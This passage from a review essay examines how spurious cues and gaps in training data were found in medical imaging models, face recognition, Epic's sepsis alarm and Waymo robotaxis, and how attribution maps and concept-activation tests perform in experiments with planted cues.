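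Faults are harder to find in a large model. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It performed as well as the best opaque method, but it had more than 4,000 terms. They examined only the six terms that most raised the predicted risk for each of three patients. Someone who checks a model this way could easily miss a bad rule that affects a small group.

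The argument is also harder to apply to images. The pneumonia records had named inputs, whereas an X-ray consists of pixels, and no single pixel means the same thing from one image to the next. Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where interpretable models could replace opaque ones, but a model with a simple form can still be hard to understand if its inputs are obscure. With the linear genetic scores described earlier, people can read every weight and still not know which inputs matter. On balance, Rudin's case is strongest for tables of named measurements, where developers can build a transparent model with little effort and compare its accuracy with that of an opaque one. The remaining cases all involve images.

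### Pneumonia on X-rays from different hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained convolutional networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on the Indiana images.

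The fault lay in how the two sources differed. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a model could do well just by recognising the hospital. Suppose it gave every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without it came from the NIH. For a score with only two values, the AUC is the average of these two shares:

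$$\text{AUC} \approx \frac{0.91 + 0.80}{2} \approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues ran this check on their test images and got 0.861, without looking at a single lung.

The trained network had an AUC of only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, so its Indiana score was no worse than its scores within the hospitals that supplied its training data. Mixing images from the two hospitals had inflated the AUC to 0.931. A developer who broke the score down by hospital would have noticed the problem without any external test.

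Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from each. Maps of the image regions it used highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of about 36 squares per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have removed the cue.

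The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers changed the training data and retrained the model. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying how unevenly the cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on held-out images | AUC on Indiana images |
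|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the hospitals' pneumonia rates differed, the better the network scored on held-out images, but its Indiana score was always lower than with the balanced data. This is good evidence that the difference in rates caused the networks to rely on which hospital an image came from. The size of the loss is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The experiment also does not account for every difference between the hospitals. Mount Sinai's X-rays came mostly from patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the software that labelled those X-rays was more likely to count a case as positive.

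Training on images from a single hospital does not necessarily avoid the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

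*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a later attempt at a remedy, a network trained to ignore whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. It did better at outside hospitals than a standard network, which also suggests that the standard network relied on cues from the way hospitals take X-rays.

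### Hip fractures and the hospital's routine

In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018), the researchers exposed this kind of fault without an external test. They used only images from Mount Sinai but chose the test cases differently. Their model detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. From the same images, they could also predict the scanner model (AUC 1.00), its manufacturer (0.98) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). These details help predict fractures because hospitals handle patients differently when they suspect one. Hospital records of this sort predicted fractures better on their own (0.89) than the images did.

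Badgeley and colleagues tested how much the image model depended on such details by pairing fracture cases with increasingly similar patients who had no fracture.

| How the researchers chose the patients without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in scanner and other hospital details | 0.52 |

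With all the known differences removed, the model did no better than guessing. Matching only by age and sex, the details that public datasets are most likely to include, would not have exposed the fault. The test also can't show that the scanner alone was responsible, because the last step matched many hospital details at once.

The data alone may not be to blame. Badgeley and colleagues shrank the X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels and then reduced each one to ten summary numbers, so the model may have had little information about the fracture itself. They also applied the matching test to a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues built in Australia, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. That model used high-resolution images cropped to the hip joint, and its data had fewer recorded details and weaker links between those details and fractures. A model can therefore pass this kind of test, but the comparison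 doesn't show which of these differences made it pass.

### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system from similar data. All 408 positive images came from an online collection drawn from sources such as figures in scientific papers, while the negative images came from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore perfectly predicted the diagnosis.

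The networks did very well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer problems because the positive and negative cases came from the same region. Those networks also did well on held-out images from their own dataset and poorly on the other dataset.

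DeGrave and colleagues tested some possible causes of this drop. Simpler models had the same problem, so the networks' complexity did not cause it. The gap also remained when the researchers counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on them. They checked this because the published figures might have shown unusually clear cases of the disease, which would have made the external test harder.

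To find the cues the network used, the researchers applied feature attribution, which highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the left and right markers, added arrows and the edges of the picture. They then tested these features by editing images. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, none lowered the odds as much and only four raised them more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in positive cases, also raised the odds sharply.

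The edits prove that the network used these cues in the edited images, which an attribution map alone could not do. They don't show how much each cue contributed to overall accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues estimate that less than half of the performance came from real signs of disease, because half of it vanished on external data and some cues, such as the patient's position, also worked at the new hospitals. A model could therefore pass an external test by using the same shortcut. They conclude that developers should have to explain such models before hospitals use them. This requirement is less strict than Rudin's because it would still allow opaque models.

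*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative cases in COVIDx, a public collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. DeGrave's positive Spanish images came from one of those three. The two results are compatible, because DeGrave's team had combined those images with negative ones from another collection, and because a check for sharpness and contrast would not detect side markers or shoulders.

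It is unclear whether any patient was harmed. According to Imaging Technology News, there was evidence that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the faulty models, but it was not known whether they used it for care or only for research. DeGrave thought that clinical use was rare or nonexistent, since doctors usually relied on laboratory tests.

### Rulers and ink on photographs of skin

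Two stories about skin-cancer software are widely known, but the evidence for them is thinner than for the X-ray cases. The first is the ruler story mentioned earlier, which rests on dermatologists' habit of measuring only the lesions that worry them. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces it to press coverage of a study by Esteva and colleagues. The coverage reported that the algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Branwen notes that the study itself does not mention the problem, and that it is unclear how the team detected or fixed it. Novoa, a member of the team, also co-wrote a three-page commentary, *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), but it discusses letters to a journal and is not a controlled test. The ruler story is plausible, but these sources give no measurement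 of the effect.

Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of ink directly by running Moleanalyzer-Pro, a commercial product, on photographs of lesions with and without the purple marks that doctors sometimes draw to highlight them. According to Branwen, the software assigned a higher probability of cancer when the marks were present. So it responded to the ink, but nobody has shown that its training data were unrepresentative. Branwen points out that the ink may be a useful sign of a doctor's concern, and that using it could even improve accuracy if doctors mark lesions the same way wherever the software is used. The ink would become a spurious cue at a clinic where staff mark every lesion or none.

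### Horses with a copyright tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers have used to compare image-recognition systems. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of two systems that scored very well on it. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises small patches of an image in a long list of numbers.

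Researchers applied layer-wise relevance propagation to two image classifiers, a neural network and a Fisher-vector system. This form of feature attribution works backwards through a system and divides its output score among the pixels. For a photograph of a horse, most of the network's score went to the horse and rider, while most of the Fisher-vector system's score went to the lower left corner, where a tag named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The held-out pictures had the tags too, so testing the system on them did not reveal the problem.

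Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed this by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the system's evidence for a horse, and adding it to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". Cutting out the tag left the neural network's answer almost unchanged. These edits show that the system relied on the tag, and the source of that reliance in the data is easy to see. Retraining the system without the tags would have completed the proof, but another explanation is unlikely.

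The neural network had its own fault, which was harder to find than the horse fault that retellings sometimes wrongly attribute to it. The network accepted only square pictures, so the developers had filled in the borders of the others, and for aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue. The network came to use these borders as a sign of an aeroplane. Researchers missed this when they looked through attribution maps for all 20 kinds of object, and found it only with software that groups similar maps together. Changing the filling then strongly affected the network's answers.

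Researchers often call such systems "Clever Hans" predictors. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that Hans was a horse who seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' faces, and he failed when he couldn't see them.

### The tank detector that learned the weather

The most famous story of this kind probably never happened. In the story, an army trains a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network passes every test on held-out photographs but fails on new ones. Someone eventually notices that all the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those without on a cloudy day, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

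Branwen collected versions of the story and looked for the original. The versions differ on almost everything, including the decade, the country, whether the tanks were American, Soviet or made of plywood, and whether the sunny photographs were the ones with tanks. In some versions, the cue is the angle of the shadows or the film processing. None leads back to a report by anyone who took part. The earliest full printed version that Branwen found is a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus left out that word when he retold the story in a book the same year. Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks* describes a separate search, in which he considered a widely used set of military photographs as the source but rejected it because the 1992 article came first.

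Laveen Kanal and a colleague actually worked on detecting tanks for the US Army in the early 1960s, and Kanal recalled that the research went well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Their method removed the overall brightness of the photographs, which would have made the mistake in the story difficult to make. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote that he had attended a talk on such a system about half a century earlier and had suggested that it was merely telling bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen thinks that people repeated this suggestion until they took it as fact. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the evidence better than a real failure with no witnesses.

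Branwen's essay includes a real case that closely resembles the legend. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had students photograph 54 kinds of insect in alcohol, one box of specimens at a time. Each box held one kind, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but an attribution map showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. The essay also describes an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to test whether people would notice. At least one retelling presents this as a mistake.

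### What exposed each fault

| Case | What first exposed the fault | Evidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma and pneumonia | A readable model, which happened to be among the methods under comparison | Knowledge of how hospitals treated asthma |
| Pneumonia on X-rays | External test | Retraining with different pneumonia rates |
| X-ray machines at Mount Sinai | Looking through the images by hand, after a network had told the departments apart | Different machines and image formats in the two departments |
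| Hip fractures | Test on matched patients | Loss of all accuracy after matching, but no retraining |
| COVID-19 on X-rays | External test, then attribution maps | Edited images and checks of other explanations |
| Rulers on skin | Unclear | A remark in press coverage |
| Ink on skin | Photographs with and without ink | A changed score, but no demonstrated fault in the data |
| Horses | Attribution map | Edited images |
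| Aeroplanes | Software that groups attribution maps | Different filling at the borders |
| Insects | Attribution map | The photographer's routine |

How often a method appears in this table is not a sound basis for ranking it. Attribution maps appear often partly because many researchers use them, and nobody knows how many faults those researchers missed with the same maps. The aeroplane case shows that people can miss faults this way even when they are looking for them. The table also omits faults that no method exposed, because there are no case reports of them.

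Systems without faults are also missing from these case reports, because researchers who check a model and find nothing wrong have little to publish. The sound hip-fracture model appears here only because Badgeley and colleagues used it as a comparison. Branwen argues that if unrepresentative data often made deployed systems useless, people would have many real examples to cite instead of a legend about tanks. This argument is reasonable for complete failures, which are hard to overlook, but weaker for a model like the pneumonia network, which still worked fairly well at a new hospital while partly relying on the wrong things.

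All the systems in the table except Moleanalyzer-Pro were research models. The investigators could obtain the training images, look inside the models and, in some cases, retrain them on different data. Outsiders who suspect a fault in a commercial product can usually do little more than feed it new cases and record its outputs.

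## Observation of deployed systems: failures found after release

A system in commercial use processes far more cases than any test contains, and users, regulators and outside researchers can observe its performance. They have found serious failures this way in face-recognition software, a hospital alarm for sepsis and driverless taxis, but have rarely been able to show that the training data caused them.

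### Face analysis and face recognition

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The usual collections of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people (about 80% in one and 86% in another), so a program could do badly on darker skin and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and counted errors for each combination of skin type and gender.

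| Program | Errors on lighter-skinned men | Errors on darker-skinned women | Errors on darker-skinned women, repeat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The last column comes from Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019), which repeated the test after the companies had released new versions. The improvement is what one would expect if the original training data had contained too few darker-skinned women. But Microsoft announced that it had expanded its training data and improved the classifier, so the lower error rate doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the data. Retraining the old classifier on the new data would have isolated the effect of the data.

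*Gender Shades* studied programs that classify faces rather than identify people. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the study prompted NIST to start testing, in late 2019, how the accuracy of face recognition differs between demographic groups. NIST ran 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. Many of the algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Some algorithms from China had low false-match rates for East Asian faces, which NIST took as a sign that more diverse training data might help. NIST did not investigate the cause, and it had access only to the algorithms, not to their training data.

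British police forces have a similar problem with the software they use to search the more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Cognitec, which makes the software, released this version in 2020. The National Physical Laboratory tested it for the Home Office, which published the results in December 2025.

The facial recognition program gives each stored photograph a similarity score and returns those above a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measures how often a search for someone who is not in the database still returns a possible match. At one low threshold, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women, so the average for Black people understates the rate for Black women. A higher threshold would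 produce fewer false matches but miss more true ones.

The police facial recognition software was about five years old when the public learned of the bias, and difficulty in detecting the fault explains only part of the delay. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, was in regular contact with the Home Office and the police but learned of the bias only in the week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

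The APCC, which represents elected police commissioners, acknowledged that mitigations were now in place but concluded that police had used the technology "without adequate safeguards". The Home Office also commissioned a test of a different algorithm, made by Idemia, that it intends to use in a new national face-matching service. Replacing the software may solve the problem for the police without anyone learning what caused it. The laboratory measured the program's answers, which aren't enough to determine whether Cognitec's training data, its method of comparing faces or something else was at fault. Cognitec has since updated the program several times, and Biometric Update notes that NIST recorded improvements, but a new version can differ from the old one in many ways, so the improvements don't identify the cause either.

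### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose software holds the medical records of many US hospitals, supplies a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published an external test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

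Wong and colleagues examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019 and found that Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of only 0.63. With the alert threshold set within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%). It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which only 843 (about one in eight) involved sepsis.

The Epic model was a form of logistic regression, so a person could have read it, but the company kept it proprietary. An outside researcher with the weights and training records could have looked for odd rules in it, much as Caruana and colleagues did with their pneumonia model.

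The lower AUC may reflect differences between Michigan's patients and those at the three original health systems, or changes in medical practice since 2015. Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently from Epic, so part of the gap may come from how they measured performance.

A later study of the same hospital suggests that the model relies partly on signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, just as the hip-fracture model relied on hospital routine. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested the model on about 77,000 patients. Its AUC was 0.87 for predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 for only those made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, barely better than guessing, for only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. A developer who tested the model on whole stays would have seen a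 good score, even though an alarm is of little use once a doctor already suspects sepsis.

In October 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* that Epic had revised the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. Local training is a sensible remedy for differences between hospitals, but it would not by itself stop a model from learning to follow doctors' decisions. Because Epic changed the definition and the training data together, better results from the new version would not show which of the two had caused the original problems.

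### Recalls of medical devices

US regulators require makers of medical devices to report recalls, so researchers can count failures rather than rely on striking examples. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices that the Food and Drug Administration had authorised by late 2024. Sixty of them had a total of 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Many of the recalled devices had reached the market without clinical validation, meaning tests of how well they work on patients.

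The timing suggests that ordinary use quickly exposed problems that testing before sale had missed. It doesn't prove that clinical validation would have caught them, since validated and unvalidated devices may differ in other ways. The most common reason for a recall was an error in diagnosis or measurement, which could result from a programming bug as easily as from a gap in the training data. The proportion of devices recalled, about 6%, is a poor estimate of how many have faults, because unnoticed faults don't lead to recalls.

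### Waymo's robotaxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Companies must report safety defects to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and their filings are more detailed than is usual for commercial AI systems. Waymo issued at least five safety recalls between December 2025 and November 2026, including one related to flooding that is not in the table below. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), the two November recalls each appear to cover the entire driverless fleet.

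| Recall filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Events reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus still had its stop signals out | 12 citations, no collisions |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones | At least 13 entries |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove in closed freeway lanes | 11 incidents, no collisions |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | A collision |

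Waymo had extensive driving experience before the school-bus fault. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports a total of 100 million miles by July 2025, with about two million more each week by October. But the fault shows that such a total can reveal little about new software.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. The feature was older, but this behaviour began with the August release, so it could not have appeared in the first 100 million miles. The release reached much of the fleet in mid-September, and the first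 known event followed on 22 September.

NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. The car had stopped, then driven around the front of a school bus and past its extended stop arm, near children who were getting off. The regulator judged that other such incidents had probably happened, given the number of miles Waymo was driving. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in school-bus incidents, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

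Waymo attributes the fault to a change in its prediction method and to the priority the system gave to keeping out of the way. The timing is fairly good evidence for this account, because the behaviour began with one release. The company mentions no gap in the training data, and the behaviour doesn't imply one.

The incidents continued after the update. Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*, a summary of reporting by The Verge, reports at least 24 violations in Austin, Texas, since the start of the school year, at least four of them after the update. Waymo also tested its software on more school buses, apparently with the Austin district's help. According to testimony submitted to the Oregon Legislature, the company brought two cars, and a school official provided seven buses from different manufacturers. The testimony does not show that Waymo retrained its software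 on the recordings or that the tests reduced the number of violations.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigators, describes a later incident in which a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus on 12 January 2026. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus. From the roadside, the failure would have looked much like the one in September, but the recorded question and answer point to a different, partly human cause. The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

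In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator identified came after the update. This is weaker evidence against the update than it sounds, because the fault had existed for only about two months beforehand, while the regulator could draw on almost a year afterwards. To judge the update, the regulator would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to the blog Bot Mutiny (2026). The regulator plans to assess whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

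### Construction zones, closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo began offering public freeway rides in November 2025 (Knutsson, *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*). The first construction-zone entry Waymo listed for the regulator happened about five months later. If the cars had kept driving two million miles a week, their total would have passed 170 million by then. That total includes city streets, so it doesn't show how much experience the cars had on freeways, let alone near roadworks.

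In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones on 11 and 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes meant to improve how its cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The company restricted freeway driving again and, three weeks later, decided on a recall. Waymo also mentions "other events" that it does not list, so these 13 entries into construction areas are a minimum.

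Waymo states that the system put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These describe what the system did wrong, and a failure to recognise the zone could have many causes. The regulator's form has a separate field for the cause of a defect, which Waymo left blank in both this filing and the one about school buses. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority and slows the car when it may be in one, and Waymo also changed its operations. Even if this remedy had worked perfectly, nobody outside the company could have told which change had fixed the problem.

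Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. According to Rivers, its cars were involved in eight incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In one case, a car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and the company stopped freeway rides nationwide. It was still working on a remedy for closed lanes when it filed the recall. The incidents resemble those of the spring, but similar behaviour can have different causes, as it did with the school buses.

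Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) briefly describes the collision that preceded the hand-signal recall. A car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall. Here too, the article identifies the situation that led to the failure but gives no evidence of a gap in the training data.

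The faults near roadworks and school buses do not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. The company says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes. Faults in such uncommon situations hardly change the overall crash rate, just as errors in a rare group hardly change a model's average accuracy.

### How much outsiders know about the training data

The lack of information about Waymo's training data is typical. In *AI Data Transparency* (2024), a study for the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, Worth, Snaith and colleagues looked for public documents about the data behind systems that had caused public concern. From a public database of AI incidents, most of them drawn from news reports, they selected 135 from January 2022 to March 2024 whose reports mentioned data. After removing duplicates and cases where the system was unclear or not clearly involved,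 they had 54 systems.

For 29 of these, they could not even identify the model responsible. This group included all seven self-driving systems and all five face-recognition systems in the sample. Without the model's name, they could not look up its training data. Products such as recommendation systems also combine several models, so an outsider may not know which one produced a harmful output.

Worth and colleagues scored the other 25 systems on ten criteria, such as whether the developer had disclosed the data's size, sources and licence. The average score was 2 out of 10, and nine systems scored zero. Six of the 25 had public information about their data sources, which is one in nine of the original 54. The scoring was lenient, since a partial description could earn a point.

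A single researcher selected and scored the systems and did not contact the companies, so the study may have missed some documents. The incident database also favours large companies and English-language news. However, none of the ten points directly concerns which people or conditions the data cover. A system could therefore score 10 out of 10 even if its documents did not show that, for example, darker-skinned women were missing from the data. Secrecy about the training data of large language models adds to the problem.

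Outsiders can trace a failure further when the training data is public. Worth and colleagues describe how the image generator Stable Diffusion produced illegal images of child sexual abuse. Its developers had trained it on LAION-5B, a public collection of images in which investigators found more than a thousand such images. This is much stronger evidence that the training data caused the failure than anyone has for the face-recognition software or the robotaxis, but it is not conclusive, because an image generator can combine things it learned from separate, legal pictures.

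Field evidence is better at revealing failures than at identifying their causes. A regulator can count the self-driving cars that passed a stopped school bus, and a hospital can count the patients an alarm missed, without knowing how the system was trained. To show that the training data caused a failure, investigators usually need that data and the means to retrain the system. Outsiders rarely have either for a commercial product.

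## Experiments with planted faults: explanations of individual decisions

Several teams have tested explanations of a model's answers by planting faults, either spurious cues or gaps, in its training data. The explanations did fairly well when the examiner already suspected a visible cue, and much worse when nobody suspected one.

### How feature attribution works

The simplest form of feature attribution is the input gradient. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight, whereas the input gradient measures how the output score changes with each pixel while the weights stay fixed. A pixel gets a high attribution if a small change in it would change the output score a lot, and the attributions for all the pixels form an attribution map.

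The toy tuberculosis program output $0.5a + 0.5b$, where $a$ was a sign of disease and $b$ was the mark of an old X-ray machine. Its gradient is 0.5 for both inputs, which shows that it relies on the mark. In a real network, the gradient varies from image to image and often jumps between neighbouring pixels, so a map of it looks grainy. SmoothGrad reduces the grain by averaging the maps from many copies of the image, each with different random noise added.

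A slope can mislead when the output has levelled off. Suppose a network's score rises in step with one input until that input reaches 1, and then stays at 1 however large the input becomes. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, which suggests that the input doesn't matter, although the whole score comes from it. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline, usually an all-black image, and adding up the slopes along a straight path to the real image:

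$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $x$ is the image, $x'$ is the baseline, $f$ is the output score, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the example, with a baseline of zero, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole score. The pixel scores always add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline.

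The formula also gives every black pixel a score of zero, even if the network relies on a black mark there, because the pixel has the same value as the all-black baseline. In the tuberculosis program, a sick patient X-rayed on a new machine has $b = 0$, so the machine's mark scores zero for that patient, and an examiner who looked only at such patients would never see the problem.

The experiments below also use guided backpropagation and SHAP. Guided backpropagation alters the gradient calculation so that only positive signals pass back through the network. SHAP averages the change in output from adding one input to every possible combination of the others. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget et al. (2024) applied SHAP to chest X-rays and found that a model used pacemakers as a sign of an enlarged heart. They warn that SHAP explains one image at a time, so it may miss a cue that affects whole images,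 such as the noise of a particular scanner.

### How concept activation testing works

TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures how much a class score depends on a concept the examiner chooses, such as a hospital tag or floppy ears.

1. The examiner collects some images that contain the concept and some that don't.
2. The network processes all of them, and the examiner records the activity of one inner layer as a list of numbers for each image.
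3. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of lists. Its weights form a vector $v$ that points from "no tag" towards "tag".
4. For images of the class in question, the examiner calculates how fast the class score rises as the layer's activity $a$ moves in that direction:

$$S = \nabla_a f(a) \cdot v$$

If the layer had two units, with slopes of 0.5 and 1, and the vector were (0.6, 0.8), $S$ would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.1. A positive $S$ means making the activity more "tag-like" raises the class score. The TCAV score summarises this sensitivity for a whole class.

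TCAV can detect cues that have no single location in the image, which an attribution map can't easily show. But it gives information only about concepts someone thought to test.

### Planting a tag, a stripe and a blur

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in three collections of images. The first had 12,282 training X-rays of children's hands, which a network had to sort into five stages of bone development. The second had 5,778 training X-rays of knees, with five grades of arthritis, and the third had photographs of ten dog breeds. The cues were a hospital's "MGH" tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. For example, the researchers could add the tag to every training hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty.

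To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to images that the network had not assigned to the chosen class and counted how many switched to that class. The experiment included only networks they classified as faulty, where more than 85% of the images switched, or normal, where fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

They then compared attribution maps using a measure of visual similarity that is close to 0 for unrelated pictures and 1 for identical ones. They counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. The ranges in the table cover all three image collections, and "three methods" means the input gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

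| Maps compared | Tag, three methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, three methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network and an ideal map of the cue alone (images with the cue) | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Normal network and the same ideal map (images with the cue) | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 | not given | not given |
| Faulty and normal networks (images with the cue) | 0.45–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 | 0.33–0.56 | 0.51–0.73 |
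| Faulty and normal networks (images without the cue) | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.22–0.38 | 0.64–0.71 |

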